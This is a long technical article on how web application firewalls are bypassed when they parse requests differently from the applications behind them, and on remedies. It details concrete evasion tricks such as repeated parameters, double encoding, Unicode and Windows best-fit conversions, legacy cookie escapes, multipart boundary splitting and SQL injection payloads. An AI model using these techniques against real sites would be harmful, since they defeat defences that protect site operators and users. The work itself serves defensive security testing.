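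Balduzzi and colleagues scanned 5,016 popular websites to find out how common each behaviour was. For each page they requested the original address, the address with a changed value, and the address with both values. The site was using the first value if the third page resembled the first, and the last value if it resembled the second. On 25 percent of the sites, behaviour varied between pages, usually because the site mixed technologies, such as PHP with a few old Perl scripts. A further 238 sites, almost 5 percent, returned a database error when a legitimate parameter appeared twice.

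The scan is now old, and it inferred the behaviour from how similar the pages looked, so one misjudged page was enough to make a site count as inconsistent. The 25 percent figure still matters to anyone who sets up a firewall, because a single site-wide setting such as "use the last value" would be wrong on some pages of an inconsistent site.

Two parts of one application can also use different values for the same parameter. The OWASP testing guide, in *OTG-INPVAL-004*, describes such a flaw in Blogger. A request to add an author to a blog carried two `blogID` values, the attacker's and then the victim's. Blogger checked permission for the first and added the author to the second, so the attacker could take over the victim's blog. A firewall could have blocked the request only with a rule against repeating that field. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of attack patterns, also warns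 programmers about repeated parameters. An operator can block repeats on most fields, but not on groups of checkboxes, which normally send one parameter per ticked box under the same name.

### Ethiack's test of 17 configurations

Ethiack, which sells automated security testing, had a client whose ASP.NET application copied a parameter into JavaScript. The firewall blocked the usual attacks. However, ASP.NET joins the values of repeated parameters with commas, and commas can separate expressions in JavaScript. Mendes and his colleagues therefore split their attack code across several parameters with the same name, and the server joined the pieces.

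They then tried the idea on 17 firewall configurations, most of them on default settings, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Akamai, Fortinet, F5 and open-appsec. They wrote three inputs by hand. One was a plain injection in a single parameter, and the other two spread their code over repeated parameters. The plain injection got past 3 configurations (17.6 percent), and the two inputs with repeated parameters got past 9 and 12 (52.9 and 70.6 percent). Five configurations blocked all three inputs: Google's, Microsoft's and three of open-appsec's, each at a different sensitivity setting.

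Mendes attributes the rise to parameter pollution, but the inputs with repeated parameters also broke up suspicious words and hid them behind variables. Nobody sent the same disguised code in a single parameter, so the test cannot separate the effect of the pollution from that of the disguise. Each percentage also comes from one input, and the 17 configurations were not all independent products, since five were rule sets for Amazon's firewall and three were settings of open-appsec. The results do show that blocking a plain attack is poor evidence that a firewall will block the same attack split into pieces.

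Mendes also concludes that firewalls based on machine learning performed better. The three that did were all open-appsec configurations, but Google's and Microsoft's rules blocked just as many of the handwritten inputs. Google's rules were set to maximum sensitivity, and Ethiack did not measure how many harmless requests any configuration blocked.

Ethiack next ran an autonomous tool against the configurations that had blocked everything. It found a way past open-appsec within 30 seconds and one past Microsoft's rules, but none past Google's. The Microsoft bypass needed no repeated parameter. It placed two backslashes before a quotation mark, which JavaScript read as an escaped backslash followed by an unescaped quotation mark. The firewall treated the quotation mark as escaped and therefore harmless.

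### Decode fully, then judge

The double encoding in the first section worked because IIS checked a value between two decodings. The general rule is to finish all decoding before checking a value. If the firewall checks a value v and the application then applies a further step g, the check is reliable only if g(v) is safe whenever v is. Percent-decoding does not meet this condition, since it can turn harmless text into almost anything. *Lost In Translation* (Barnett and Barnett, 2025), slides from the Black Hat security conference, classifies such mistakes under CWE-180, the standard catalogue number for checking before decoding.

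Searching for the encoded forms instead of decoding them soon becomes unworkable. Bod shows that `%25%32%66` decodes to `%2f`, which decodes to a slash. The more familiar `%252f` gives the same result, as do `%25%32f` and `%252%66`, so one slash has four doubly encoded spellings, not counting differences in letter case.

The order of the decodings matters as much as their number. A JSON string may write any character as `\u` and four hexadecimal digits, so `\u0025` is a percent sign. Suppose that a program receives `\u002541` in a JSON body, and that both the firewall and the application undo JSON escapes once and percent-encoding once, but in opposite orders:

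| | Firewall | Application |
|---|---|---|
| Received | `\u002541` | `\u002541` |
| After the first step | `\u002541` (no percent-encoding to undo) | `%41` (JSON escape undone) |
| After the second step | `%41` (JSON escape undone) | `A` (percent-encoding undone) |

The firewall and the application run the same decoders but end with different values. To match the application, the firewall therefore has to copy its sequence of steps, not just decode the same number of times.

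Some operators try to avoid a mismatch by having the firewall decode a value repeatedly until it stops changing. This handles values encoded several times, but it also changes values that the application would have left alone. For example, someone who searches a programming site for `%41` sends `%2541`, which the firewall turns into `A`. If the firewall decodes only a copy and forwards the original, the search still works. The firewall may still raise false alarms, for instance when someone asks on a forum about an encoded attack. It can also miss an attack that depends on a percent sign removed by the extra decoding. Checking the value after every round, as ModSecurity's `multiMatch` option does, avoids that miss but raises more false alarms. The application's own programmers have an easier task because they can decode each value once in one place, check the result and use exactly that.

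### Characters that change after the check

Text can also change when a program converts or normalizes its characters. Unicode gives every character a number, called a code point, which is U+002F for the slash. UTF-8 stores each code point in one to four bytes, and the slash takes one, `2F`. Some early decoders also accepted `C0 AF` as a slash, because stripping the marker bits from those two bytes leaves 00000 and 101111, which together make `2F`. A filter that searched for the byte `2F` missed this "overlong" slash, and IIS had such a flaw in 2000. RFC 3629, the UTF-8 standard of 2003, fixed the problem by forbidding overlong forms, so that each character has exactly one valid encoding. Modern decoders normally reject overlong forms.

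No such rule covers compatibility normalization, a Unicode operation that replaces variant characters with plain equivalents. It makes searching easier, since the wide `２` in much East Asian text becomes an ordinary `2`. It also turns some harmless characters into dangerous ones. *WAF Bypassing with Unicode Compatibility* lists several of these. One is `‥` (U+2025), a single character that looks like two dots:

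1. The firewall searches a file name for two full stops. It finds the single character U+2025 and lets the request through.
2. The application normalizes the name, and U+2025 becomes two full stops.
3. The application opens the file, possibly outside the folder it meant to use.

Compatibility normalization also turns the small sign `﹤` (U+FE64) into an ordinary `<`, the character that opens a tag on a web page. Unlike percent-decoding, it gives the same result whether applied once or twice, so whoever configures the firewall needs to know only whether the application normalizes, not how many times. If the application does not normalize, doing so in the firewall produces false alarms.

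Windows converts text less predictably. It stores text as Unicode, but many programs still request it in an older character set, called a code page, that depends on the computer's language settings. When the code page lacks a character, Windows substitutes a similar one, a behavior Microsoft calls best-fit mapping. *WorstFit* (Tsai and Splitline, 2025) reports that on an English system the string `√π⁷≤∞` becomes `vp7=8`. The yen sign becomes a backslash on a Japanese system and a `Y` on a Central European one, and stays a yen sign on most others. A firewall in front of both a Japanese server and a Polish one would need a different conversion table for each.

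Windows character conversion broke a twelve-year-old security fix in PHP. When PHP ran in CGI mode, the Apache web server could pass the end of a web address to it as command-line options, which start with a dash. After a researcher exposed this in 2012, PHP's developers made the program ignore any such text that began with a dash. In 2024 Tsai and Splitline tried a soft hyphen (U+00AD), an invisible character that marks where a long word may break. It passed the check because it is not a dash. On systems with Chinese or Japanese code pages, Windows then converted it to a dash, which let attackers pass options to PHP again and take over the server (CVE-2024-4577). Language models can also receive characters that people cannot see, but that text takes effect without any conversion.

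Escaping does not protect a value that is converted afterward. Programming languages escape quotation marks before they pass a value to another program. Tsai and Splitline used wide quotation marks (U+FF02), which need no escaping. Windows converted them into ordinary ones when the receiving program read its command line in the older, non-Unicode form, so one argument became several. The attack worked from PHP, Python, Node.js and Rust. Tsai and Splitline conclude that no standard library can fully prevent it, because the receiving program triggers the conversion. Programs that read the command line in Unicode avoid the problem.

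A program does not always receive the value given in published mapping tables. In an example posted by Microsoft (2025), Raymond Chen copied the Icelandic letter `Ð` to the clipboard and read it back in an older code page that lacks the letter. The best-fit table maps `Ð` to `D`, byte `44`, but his program printed `90`.

A cruder conversion drops part of a character's number. Java holds most characters in 16 bits, but some Java decoders keep only the lower eight. Slides from Black Hat's Asian conference (Black Hat, 2026) use the Chinese character `陪` (U+966A) as an example. Its lower half is `6A`, the code for `j`, so a file name ending in `.陪sp` becomes one ending in `.jsp`, a type of file that some Java servers run as a program. Converting text to lower case can have a similar effect, since it turns the Kelvin sign (U+212A) into an ordinary `k`.

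*Lost in Translation* (2026), a blog post about the Barnetts' talk, reports that attackers are using such conversions against firewalls. Blocking every character that might turn into a dangerous one is hard to justify on a site with East Asian visitors, who type wide characters and yen signs in ordinary text. An operator who knows that the application normalizes its input can have the firewall normalize a copy in the same way. For best-fit mapping, it is usually better to fix the program on the server.

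### Cookies under an old standard

A firewall and an application can also follow different versions of one standard. Cookies are small values that a site stores in the browser and receives back in a `Cookie` header, usually as `name=value` pairs with semicolons between them. The first cookie standard, RFC 2109 of 1997, allowed more: a `$Version` marker at the start, attributes such as `$Path`, quotation marks around values, and a backslash before any character inside them. Browsers no longer support this syntax, but PortSwigger's *Bypassing WAFs with the phantom $Version cookie* shows that many web servers still do. PortSwigger sent this header to several frameworks:

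```
Cookie: $Version=1; foo="bar"; $Path="/"; $Domain=abc;
```

| Reader | Value of `foo` | Other cookies found |
|---|---|---|
| Flask, Django | `bar` | `$Version`, `$Path`, `$Domain` |
| PHP, Ruby | `"bar"`, with the quotation marks | `$Version`, `$Path`, `$Domain` |
| Spring | `"bar"`, with the quotation marks | none |
| Python's SimpleCookie | `bar` | none |

Backslashes can also make the firewall and the application read different values. Tomcat, the server in Spring's standard package, read `foo="\b\a\r"` in the old cookie syntax as `bar`, but a firewall that does not know the syntax checks the value with the backslashes still in it. Python's frameworks turn a backslash and three octal digits into a character, so `\073` becomes a semicolon. In a PortSwigger test, Amazon's firewall blocked a plain call to a forbidden function but allowed the same call with a backslash before each character,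 and also a version in octal.

The frameworks also parsed two `Cookie` headers differently. Spring read two cookies, `param1` and `param2`, whereas Flask and Django joined the headers with a comma and named the second cookie `,param2`. A rule for `param2` would match what Spring reads but not what Flask reads.

An operator can block any `Cookie` header that contains `$Version`, because browsers do not send it. This rule is not enough for a Python application, because Python undoes escapes in quoted cookie values even when `$Version` is absent. Blocking all quotation marks in cookies may break sites that use them, so the firewall has to undo the escapes itself before it applies its rules.

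### Bodies longer than the firewall's buffer

All of these steps assume that the field lies within the part of the body that fits in the firewall's buffer, the memory that holds the body during inspection. If the application accepts bodies larger than the buffer, the firewall doesn't check the excess. With a 128 KB buffer and a 1 MB application limit, up to seven eighths of a body goes unchecked. Blocking every body over 128 KB prevents this, but also rejects legitimate large forms and uploads.

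In December 2025 researchers disclosed CVE-2025-55182, a critical flaw in React Server Components, a widely used system for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall buffered up to 128 KB of a request body, while Next.js, a popular framework built on React, accepts up to 1 MB by default. On 5 December Cloudflare began gradually raising the buffer to 1 MB so that its rules would cover as many vulnerable sites as possible (Cloudflare, 2025).

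Cloudflare's engineers then noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger buffer. Customers' traffic did not depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off, using a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. This exposed a years-old bug in an older version of Cloudflare's proxy, which tried to read a result from the test rules and crashed when there was none. From 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, sites behind the old proxy that used Cloudflare's managed rules, which accounted for about 28 percent of the HTTP traffic Cloudflare serves, returned errors.

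A change that was supposed to have no effect on customers, rather than the larger buffer itself, directly caused the outage. The case shows how much of the surrounding system can depend on a buffer size. As one remedy, Cloudflare plans to let some components pass traffic without scoring it when a configuration file is corrupt, and it expects to let customers choose whether this happens for some services. A site that chooses this stays online during such a fault, but its firewall temporarily checks nothing.

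### Writing down how each program recovers a field

The work is manageable if it starts from the fields that the application uses.

1. List every parameter, body field, cookie and header that the application uses. Put those that reach a database query, a file name, a command or a web page at the top.

2. Give each field one column for the firewall and one for the application. In each column, note where the program looks for the field, whether case matters in its name, which value it takes when the field is repeated, what it decodes and in what order, which character set it assumes, whether it normalizes, and how much of the body it reads.

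3. Fill in the application's column by experiment. On a test copy without the firewall, log each value just before the application uses it, and send harmless probes:

| Probe | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| `id=1&id=2` | `1`, `2`, `1,2` or a list |
| `id=%2541` | `%41` after one decoding, `A` after two |
| `name=Zo%C3%AB` | `Zoë` if the application assumes UTF-8 |
| `id=%EF%BC%92` (a wide `２`) | an ordinary `2` if something normalizes the value |
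| `Cookie: $Version=1; foo="\b\a\r"` | `bar` if the server removes the backslashes |
| a long body whose last field is a known word | the word, if the application reads that far |

4. Fill in the firewall's column the same way. Add a temporary rule that logs a made-up word such as `marigold`, then send the word doubly encoded, in wide letters, in the second of two repeated parameters, inside a quoted cookie and beyond the buffer limit. The firewall's documentation is a useful starting point, but Bod's entry for Django shows that published tables can be wrong.

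5. Mark every row where the columns differ. Change the application if possible, for example by making it refuse a repeated `id` or decode only once. Otherwise change the firewall's settings for that page, or have it reject the ambiguous form. If none of these is possible, record that the firewall's rules do not protect that field.

6. Repeat the affected rows after an upgrade to the framework or the firewall, or after moving the application to a server with different language settings.

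## Testing for disagreements and removing them at the perimeter

Filling in a table of firewall and application behaviour by hand finds only the differences the tester thought to probe for. To look for others, a tester can use differential testing, which means running the same inputs through two or more programs that should treat them alike and examining every input on which the results differ. Researchers have used this method on compilers, browsers and web servers.

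### Altering the wrapping and keeping the attack

A differential test of a firewall and the application behind it has five steps.

1. Write a grammar for valid requests and generate requests from it. Put the same plain attack, such as a script tag, in one field of each.
2. Alter the wrapping at random, for example a header's spelling, a separator or a line break. Leave the attack itself unchanged.
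3. Send each altered request through the firewall to the application.
4. Have the application log the value that it extracted from each field.
5. Reduce every hit to the smallest alteration that still works.

The tester usually cannot see which fields a commercial firewall extracted, so the attack has to stay the same while the request around it changes. If the firewall blocks the plain request but lets the altered one through, its rules cover the attack, and the alteration must have kept the firewall from finding the attack or made it give up parsing. If the attack were disguised as well, the rules might instead have failed to recognize it, an ambiguity present in Ethiack's comparison of 17 configurations.

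The last step is necessary because random testing often makes several alterations to the same request. Akhavani and colleagues describe a request with a null byte in one place and `Utf-8` instead of `utf-8` in another. The null byte gets the request past the firewall by itself, and the capital letter has no effect. Unless the tester removes alterations that have no effect, the same flaw appears in the results many times under different descriptions.

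### Learned models and guided fuzzers

One way to compare two programs is to learn a model of each and compare the models. The model is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one to another with each character it receives. Argyros and Stais explain the learning with a filter that blocks any text containing `<a`. The learner can only submit strings and observe whether the filter blocks them. It keeps a table:

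| Text so far | Blocked? | Blocked after adding `a`? |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | no | no |
| `<` | no | yes |
| `<a` | yes | yes |

All three rows differ, so the filter needs at least three states. The learner's first model has a single state and allows everything. A counterexample such as `<aaa<<a` refutes that model and leads the learner to add the last column. Real filters are much larger. One PHPIDS rule takes 72 states and a table of about 650,000 entries, and the whole rule set has more than 420,000 states. So Argyros and his colleagues designed a faster algorithm that handles characters in groups.

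In practice nobody can tell the learner whether its model is right. *SFADiff* (Argyros, Stais and colleagues, 2016) addresses this by learning models of two programs at once. The tool compares the models and tries each difference on the real programs. If the programs also differ, it has found a parser differential. If they don't, at least one model is wrong, and the input serves as a counterexample to correct it. The tool found three new differences between the firewalls PHPIDS and Expose and the major browsers of the time, all of which allowed cross-site scripting. It stops when the two models agree, so it misses any behaviour that neither model has captured.

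A fuzzer tries large numbers of odd inputs without using a model. *T-Reqs* (Jabiyev, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) applies fuzzing to request smuggling. Its fuzzer generates requests from a grammar, mutates them, sends them through several proxies and records what each proxy forwards. A separate parser then reads the forwarded requests, and the fuzzer reports any disagreement about their bodies.

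*The HTTP Garden* (Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2024) points out several weaknesses in this design. The separate parser may read a request differently from the proxy. The test can only find faults in proxies, although earlier work had traced the most severe discrepancies to the servers behind them. The fuzzer sends one request at a time, so it misses flaws that need several requests on one connection. It also does not use its results to guide later tests, so it produces many repeats.

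The HTTP Garden, a fuzzer, tests both back-end servers and proxies. Each back-end server returns the headers, body and address it extracted from a request, which shows how it interpreted that request. Each proxy forwards its requests to an echo server, which returns the exact bytes it received. For some servers, the fuzzer also records which parts of the server's code ran, and it further mutates the inputs that triggered a new combination of those parts.

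Most differences between web servers are harmless, so the Garden reports only those that are both meaningful and durable. A difference is meaningful if it remains after the tool discounts choices that the standard leaves open. It is durable if at least two back-end servers still disagree about the input after some proxy has forwarded it. Kallus and colleagues found 122 differences and judged 39 of them exploitable. Developers had patched 68 of the 122 when the paper appeared.

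The web server LiteSpeed read a `Content-Length` that starts with a zero as an octal number. Given `010`, a proxy that reads decimal would count ten bytes, but LiteSpeed counted eight and treated the last two as the start of the next request. Several Python servers had a similar fault with chunk sizes. Python's function for reading integers began accepting underscores between digits in version 3.6, which changed how these servers read requests, possibly without their programmers noticing.

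*Gudifu* (Jabiyev, Gavazzi and colleagues, 2024) also added guidance from inside the program and extended the search from the body to the entire request.

### WAFFLED's 1,207 bypasses

These tools compare servers with one another, while WAFFLED applies the method to firewalls. Akhavani and colleagues modified T-Reqs and sent 373,670 requests to five firewalls: Cloudflare, Azure, Google Cloud Armor, AWS WAF, and ModSecurity on nginx. These sat in front of small applications built with Flask, FastAPI, Laravel, Spring Boot, Gin, Express, and Node.js's built-in HTTP module. The firewalls ran with default settings, and the attacks were plain ones that every firewall had blocked in preliminary tests.

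A request counted as a bypass only if it passed the firewall, the framework parsed it, and the attack appeared unchanged in the result. The last two conditions were needed because most firewalls let through requests that they cannot parse. Akhavani and colleagues estimate that more than half of all mutated requests could have counted as successes under a looser criterion. Many of those would have been too malformed for any framework to accept, so the attack could not have worked.

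After reduction, 1,207 bypasses remained:

| Body format | Unique bypasses | Classes of cause | Firewalls that support the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 557 | 5 | all five |
| Multipart | 351 | 12 | all five |
| XML | 299 | 7 | Cloudflare, ModSecurity |

The number of classes is a better measure of distinct weaknesses than the number of bypasses. Two different control characters inserted at the same point in a JSON field count as two bypasses but one class, and Akhavani and colleagues counted bypasses for each pair of firewall and framework.

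One simple cause of disagreement is that some firewalls use the `Content-Type` header to decide how to parse a body. When the fuzzer removed the header from a JSON request, these firewalls did not parse the body as JSON, but a framework that expected JSON did.

A subtler cause involves multipart, the format browsers use for file uploads. The `Content-Type` header of a multipart request names a boundary, the string that separates the parts of the body. An older standard, RFC 2231, lets a sender split a long parameter value into numbered pieces that the receiver joins together. The test request gave one boundary in the ordinary way and a second one in pieces. The firewall used the ordinary boundary, found one harmless field and ignored the text after it. The framework used the boundary it had joined from the pieces and found the attack in the text the firewall had ignored.

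The criterion doesn't show that an attack would run on a real site, because the test applications only stored what they parsed. A site that handles the field's value safely would be unharmed. For Laravel, the test retrieved XML bodies with `getContent()`, which returns the raw body without parsing it as XML. Finding the attack there shows little more than that the request arrived, so some of the 299 XML cases may not be parser differentials in the sense that the others are.

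The paper's abstract lists AWS among five bypassed firewalls, but its table of firewalls marks AWS as not bypassed, and a later passage mentions that no bypass of AWS succeeded, so the paper supports a total of four bypassed firewalls.

Akhavani and colleagues also tested whether real sites accept the formats they had attacked. They report that more than 90 percent of websites accept multipart in place of the ordinary form encoding, but their sample was small and covered only one kind of page. They took 100 "forgot password" pages without a CAPTCHA, excluded about half, and converted the requests of the roughly 35 remaining sites that used form encoding. They then compared the replies to the two formats. Some password pages give everyone the same reply, so matching replies are imperfect evidence that the site read the field both times. Still, a site whose forms never send multipart may accept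 it, so an operator should block formats that a page does not need.

The vendors confirmed the findings. Google paid a bounty, Cloudflare said it was working on a fix, and Microsoft was already replacing the affected rule set with a newer one. The tests date from 2024, so they do not show which of these bypasses work today.

### Refuse, rewrite or share a parser

In the notation of the first section, an input x can bypass perfect rules only if F(x) ≠ A(x). An operator can prevent this by refusing every x on which F and A might differ, replacing x with a form on which they agree, or making F and A the same function.

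Refusing malformed requests is the simplest option, provided the firewall checks for what is valid rather than for known tricks. Kallus and colleagues found that Node.js accepted a lone carriage return as the end of a line in a chunked body, and that proxies from Google, Akamai and Apache forwarded it. Google responded by stripping the part of the line where the character had appeared, and Akamai by rejecting requests that had it there. Neither fix was complete, because the attack still worked with the character in a slightly different position. A parser that accepted only the line endings in the standard would not have needed a separate fix for each position.

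Refusing malformed requests blocks the legitimate clients that send them, such as those Amazon accommodated by leaving its load balancer lenient. The number of these clients varies by site. Before switching on a strict setting, an operator can spend a few weeks logging the requests it would block to find out how many there are.

Rewriting keeps more of this traffic. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) proposed it in *Network Intrusion Detection* to counter the evasions that Ptacek and Newsham had described. An attacker can send the letters `n`, `i`, `c` and `e` in four separate packets, then resend the packets with `r`, `o`, `o` and `t` instead. Some computers keep the first copy of a packet and some the second. A monitor that does not know which copy of each packet the receiver will keep has to consider 2⁴ = 16 possible words, including `nice` and `root`. k such packets give 2ᵏ possible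 readings, so checking them all soon becomes impractical.

A traffic normalizer sits in the path and removes the ambiguity. It stores the first letter to arrive in each position and overwrites any later copy with it, so the monitor and the computer both receive `noct`. The normalizer doesn't need to know which copy the computer would have kept, because all the copies now match.

If an application might use the first or last of two values, decode it once or twice, and normalize it or not, the field has eight possible readings. A firewall could check all eight and block the request if any looked dangerous, but this would cause more false alarms. It could instead forward the request with one value in one plain encoding, which would leave the application much less to interpret.

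Handley and colleagues acknowledge that normalizing traffic has drawbacks. Every packet carries a counter that limits how many routers it may cross, and an attacker can set it so that a packet passes the monitor and expires before reaching its target. Raising the counter prevents this but breaks `traceroute`, a diagnostic program that sends short-lived packets on purpose. A normalizer also has to store data, so an attacker can try to fill its memory, and if it then refuses traffic, the site goes offline. After a restart, it has no record of connections already open. Their program, `norm`, handled 100,000 packets a second in an in-memory test, and Paxson (2001), in *Normalizations performed by norm*, reports that it performed 54 of the 73 normalizations Handley and colleagues had identified.

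HTTP-Normalizer, a proxy by Akhavani and colleagues, rewrites multipart request bodies to remove parser disagreements. Its parser is based on the formal grammar in the standards. The proxy stores only the necessary parts of a request in a data structure, then writes a new request from that structure. This removes odd capitalization, tabs and superfluous line breaks. If a necessary part is malformed or uses an obsolete feature, the proxy rejects the request.

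Akhavani and colleagues tested their proxy on 63 bypasses sampled from all 12 multipart classes. It rejected 55 and rewrote 8, and Cloudflare's firewall then blocked all 8 rewritten requests. The proxy also accepted valid multipart bodies from the test suites of three other projects. Strict parsing therefore stopped the known bypasses in the sample, but the trial was narrow, because multipart accounts for 29 percent of the 1,207 bypasses and the proxy does not yet handle the other formats. The researchers did not fuzz the proxy, arguing that the firewall would block anything outside the known bypasses, but a random search is unlikely to have found every bypass. They also did not try it on ordinary traffic, so nobody knows how many real visitors it would turn away. Since it rejected 87 percent of the sample, its drawbacks may be close to those of refusing malformed requests.

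A rewriter can also introduce flaws, as the translation of HTTP/2 into HTTP/1.1 showed. OpenBSD's proxy relayd checked the `Content-Length` header. If a later header contained a null byte or a bare line feed, relayd then appended that header's contents to the value of the header before it. An attacker could use this to change the length after the check and smuggle a request to any server. HTTP-Normalizer's design avoids this kind of error by writing the outgoing request from the parsed values instead of editing the received text.

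The remaining option is for the firewall and the application to use the same parser, for instance by building the firewall on the application's parsing library. This removes differences between two independently written parsers, but only while both programs run the same version with the same settings and receive the message unchanged. Before OpenBSD fixed relayd, an attacker could smuggle a request from one copy of relayd to another, even though both ran the same code.

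The approach also scales badly. A cloud firewall in front of thousands of sites would need the parsers of Django, Spring, PHP and many others, plus a record of which parser each page uses. Handley and colleagues raised the same objection to giving a monitor a database of every computer on the network, because the monitor would need a model of every variant of every system. Sharing a parser is practical for a team that controls both programs, and so is going further and moving the check into the application.

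### Be liberal in what you accept?

Refusing malformed input contradicts Postel's law, a maxim of liberal acceptance that shaped the Internet. In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), an Internet Architecture Board document, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue against applying the maxim broadly. They trace it to a 1980 specification, where it follows an acknowledgment that people might interpret the text differently. Liberal acceptance helped keep early programs working together while the specifications were still imperfect.

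Thomson and Schinazi keep most of the principle, including the idea that software should survive defects and attacks, but they reject a general rule of tolerating input that the specification doesn't clearly say how to handle. If one program accepts a faulty message, the sender's programmers get no sign that anything is wrong. The fault spreads, and every new program must then accept it too. For example, some servers for TLS, the encryption protocol behind secure websites, dropped the connection when a client's opening message ended in an empty extension. These servers were common, so client programmers had to learn of the bug and work around it.

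They describe two stable outcomes. Where most programs are strict, a new program with a fault fails at once and its developers fix it. Where most are lenient, faulty programs still work, and strict new programs are at a disadvantage. They recommend "virtuous intolerance", meaning that programs report an error that someone will notice instead of guessing. This works only if enough programs do it and the specification supports them.

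Rejecting invalid input is sometimes the wrong response. BGP, the protocol that networks use to exchange routes, originally required a router to reset the session after an invalid update. Many operators ignored the rule and dropped only the affected route, and in 2015 a new standard adopted that practice with precise rules. Letting each vendor guess at a repair would have been no better than resetting the session. A firewall and the application behind it also need to handle bad input in the same way, and a standard can achieve that by prescribing either a repair or an error.

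Thomson and Schinazi also limit their advice to software that people can update. Firewalls often protect old applications that nobody maintains, and some of the clients are old too. An operator in that position cannot repair the ecosystem, but can still make the front end strict and accept losing some clients. The document replaced an earlier draft by Thomson that had `postel-was-wrong` in its name. The Internet Architecture Board's approval was "broad but not unanimous" because some people doubted that the advice applied everywhere.

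Kallus and colleagues find that the formal grammar in the HTTP/1.1 standard describes only what a sender may produce. The rules for what a receiver may accept are written in ordinary English across several documents, so two careful programmers can disagree about what "strict" means. Kallus and colleagues suggest a second formal grammar for receivers.

### Reasons to keep an imperfect firewall

Many organizations keep their firewalls despite knowing that attackers can bypass them. Argyros and Stais, who bypassed several, list cheap compliance among the reasons for having one, since in 2016 a firewall was one way to satisfy a requirement of PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards. Compliance explains why firewalls are common, but it is not evidence that they stop attacks.

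A virtual patch is a firewall rule written for one flaw in one application, to protect it while its developers prepare a repair. Cloudflare responded to the React flaw in December 2025 with a virtual patch. The firewall and the application need to parse only a few fields the same way for such a rule to work, and an operator can test those thoroughly, whereas a general rule against SQL injection requires them to parse every field on the site the same way.

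Handley and colleagues defend central monitoring because a few monitors on the main network links can watch a whole site, whereas checks on every computer are hard to install and manage. The same argument applies to a company with hundreds of applications, some of which it did not write. A firewall also stops unaltered attacks, as WAFFLED's preliminary tests showed, and such attacks make up much of what automated scanners send.

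It is unclear how much the extra effort deters attackers. Argyros and Stais released their method as an open-source tool, LightBulb, and a determined attacker can automate the search as Ethiack did. Akhavani and colleagues warn that customers may believe their firewall protects them against attacks it no longer recognizes. Operators can avoid that mistake by using the firewall to reduce noise and gain time, and fixing the application as if there were no firewall.

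### What a clean run proves

Reproducing a bypass on the real programs confirms that it exists, but a differential test that finds no bypass is much weaker evidence that there is none. If a share p of the requests a fuzzer can generate would expose a difference, the chance that n independent requests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300,000 requests and a p of one in 100,000, this is about 5 percent, so a clean run of that size is good evidence that fewer than one in 100,000 of the requests the fuzzer generates would expose a difference. An attacker needs only one such request, and can also send requests that the fuzzer would never produce.

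A firewall that passes one test can fail another. WAFFLED found no bypass in AWS's firewall, but some of Ethiack's handwritten inputs got through it. Google's and Microsoft's firewalls blocked those inputs but not all of WAFFLED's. The two tests used different settings, which accounts for some of the contrast. They also altered requests differently, since WAFFLED changed the structure of bodies and Ethiack repeated parameters. The HTTP Garden likewise found flaws in servers that earlier fuzzers had examined.

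Proving that a program matches a model takes far more queries. Argyros and colleagues discuss a standard method that can confirm a model with m states if the tester knows the real program has at most n states. The number of queries grows as n²m|Σ|ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁺¹, where |Σ| is the number of different characters. For a ten-state model, a limit of twelve states and 128 characters, that is about three billion queries. A tester who sees only which requests are blocked or allowed also cannot know the limit n.

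A clean result also applies only to the programs and settings that the tester used. WAFFLED tested default settings and popular parsers, but not parsers that developers write themselves. A difference that is harmless today may also become exploitable later. Many servers violate the standard by accepting a bare line feed after a chunk's size. Kallus and colleagues know of no proxy that would make this exploitable, but someone may write one. So it is worth keeping the inputs that produced harmless differences and running them again whenever the firewall, a proxy or the framework changes.

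## Enforcing the rule where the input is used

Refusing malformed input, rewriting it and sharing a parser are ways to make a firewall's reading F(x) match the application's reading A(x). A check at the sink, the point where input takes effect, doesn't need the two readings to match, because the program that acts on the input applies the rule to its own reading.

### Sending the value separately

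Su and Wassermann (2006), in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, use the example of an online shop that shows customers their stored credit cards of a chosen type. The shop's program pastes the customer's name and the card type into a query:

```
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2
```

The database receives one string and cannot tell which characters the programmer wrote and which came from the visitor. With a parameterized query, also known as a prepared statement, the program sends placeholders in place of the values:

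```
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname=? AND cardtype=?
```

1. The database parses this text and builds a parse tree with an empty slot for each question mark.
2. The program sends the values `John` and `2` separately.
3. The database puts the values in the slots and runs the query.

By the time the values arrive, the database has finished parsing the statement. If a visitor sends `2 OR 1=1` as the card type, the database either rejects it because it is not a number or converts it to 2, as MySQL does. It never treats `OR` as an operator. It also doesn't matter how often the application decoded the value, or which of two repeated parameters it used, because any value ends up in the same slot.

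According to *SQL Injection*, a page of the PHP manual, placeholders work only for data. If visitors can choose which column to sort by, the program has to put the column's name into the statement itself, and should first check it against a list of allowed names. Placeholders also protect only the query that uses them. One program can safely store a dangerous value through a placeholder, and another can later read it and paste it into a new query. Placeholders don't control who can see which data, either. If the shop takes `uname` from the request without checking who has logged in, anyone can type another customer's name and get that customer's card numbers from a valid query.

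### Injection as a change in the parse tree

Su and Wassermann define injection by the structure of the query instead of by suspicious words. Their shop doubles every quotation mark in the input, a common way to stop a visitor from ending a string early. This does not help with the card type, which is a number and has no quotation marks around it. With the expected input, the condition after `WHERE` has this tree:

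```
AND
├── uname = 'John'
└── cardtype = 2
```

With `2 OR 1=1`, the tree changes, because `AND` binds more tightly than `OR` in SQL:

```
OR
├── AND
│   ├── uname = 'John'
│   └── cardtype = 2
└── 1 = 1
```

In the first tree, the visitor's `2` is a complete number with its own node. In the second, the visitor's text is split between the `2` at the bottom left, the `OR` at the top and the `1 = 1` on the right. No node covers exactly that text, because the smallest node that contains all of it is the top one, which also contains the programmer's `uname = 'John'`. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the database returns every customer's card numbers.

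The general definition has two conditions. Let q be the finished query and U the set of grammatical forms that the programmer allows visitors to supply, such as numbers and strings. Then q is an injection attack if

1. q has a valid parse tree, and
2. for at least one input, no node of that tree has a form in U and covers exactly the text of that input.

The first condition excludes malformed queries, which the database would reject anyway. Programmers can adjust the definition by changing the set U. For example, the bug tracker Bugzilla lets users save search conditions, so its programmers would include whole conditions in U. A saved condition that is always true would then not count as an attack.

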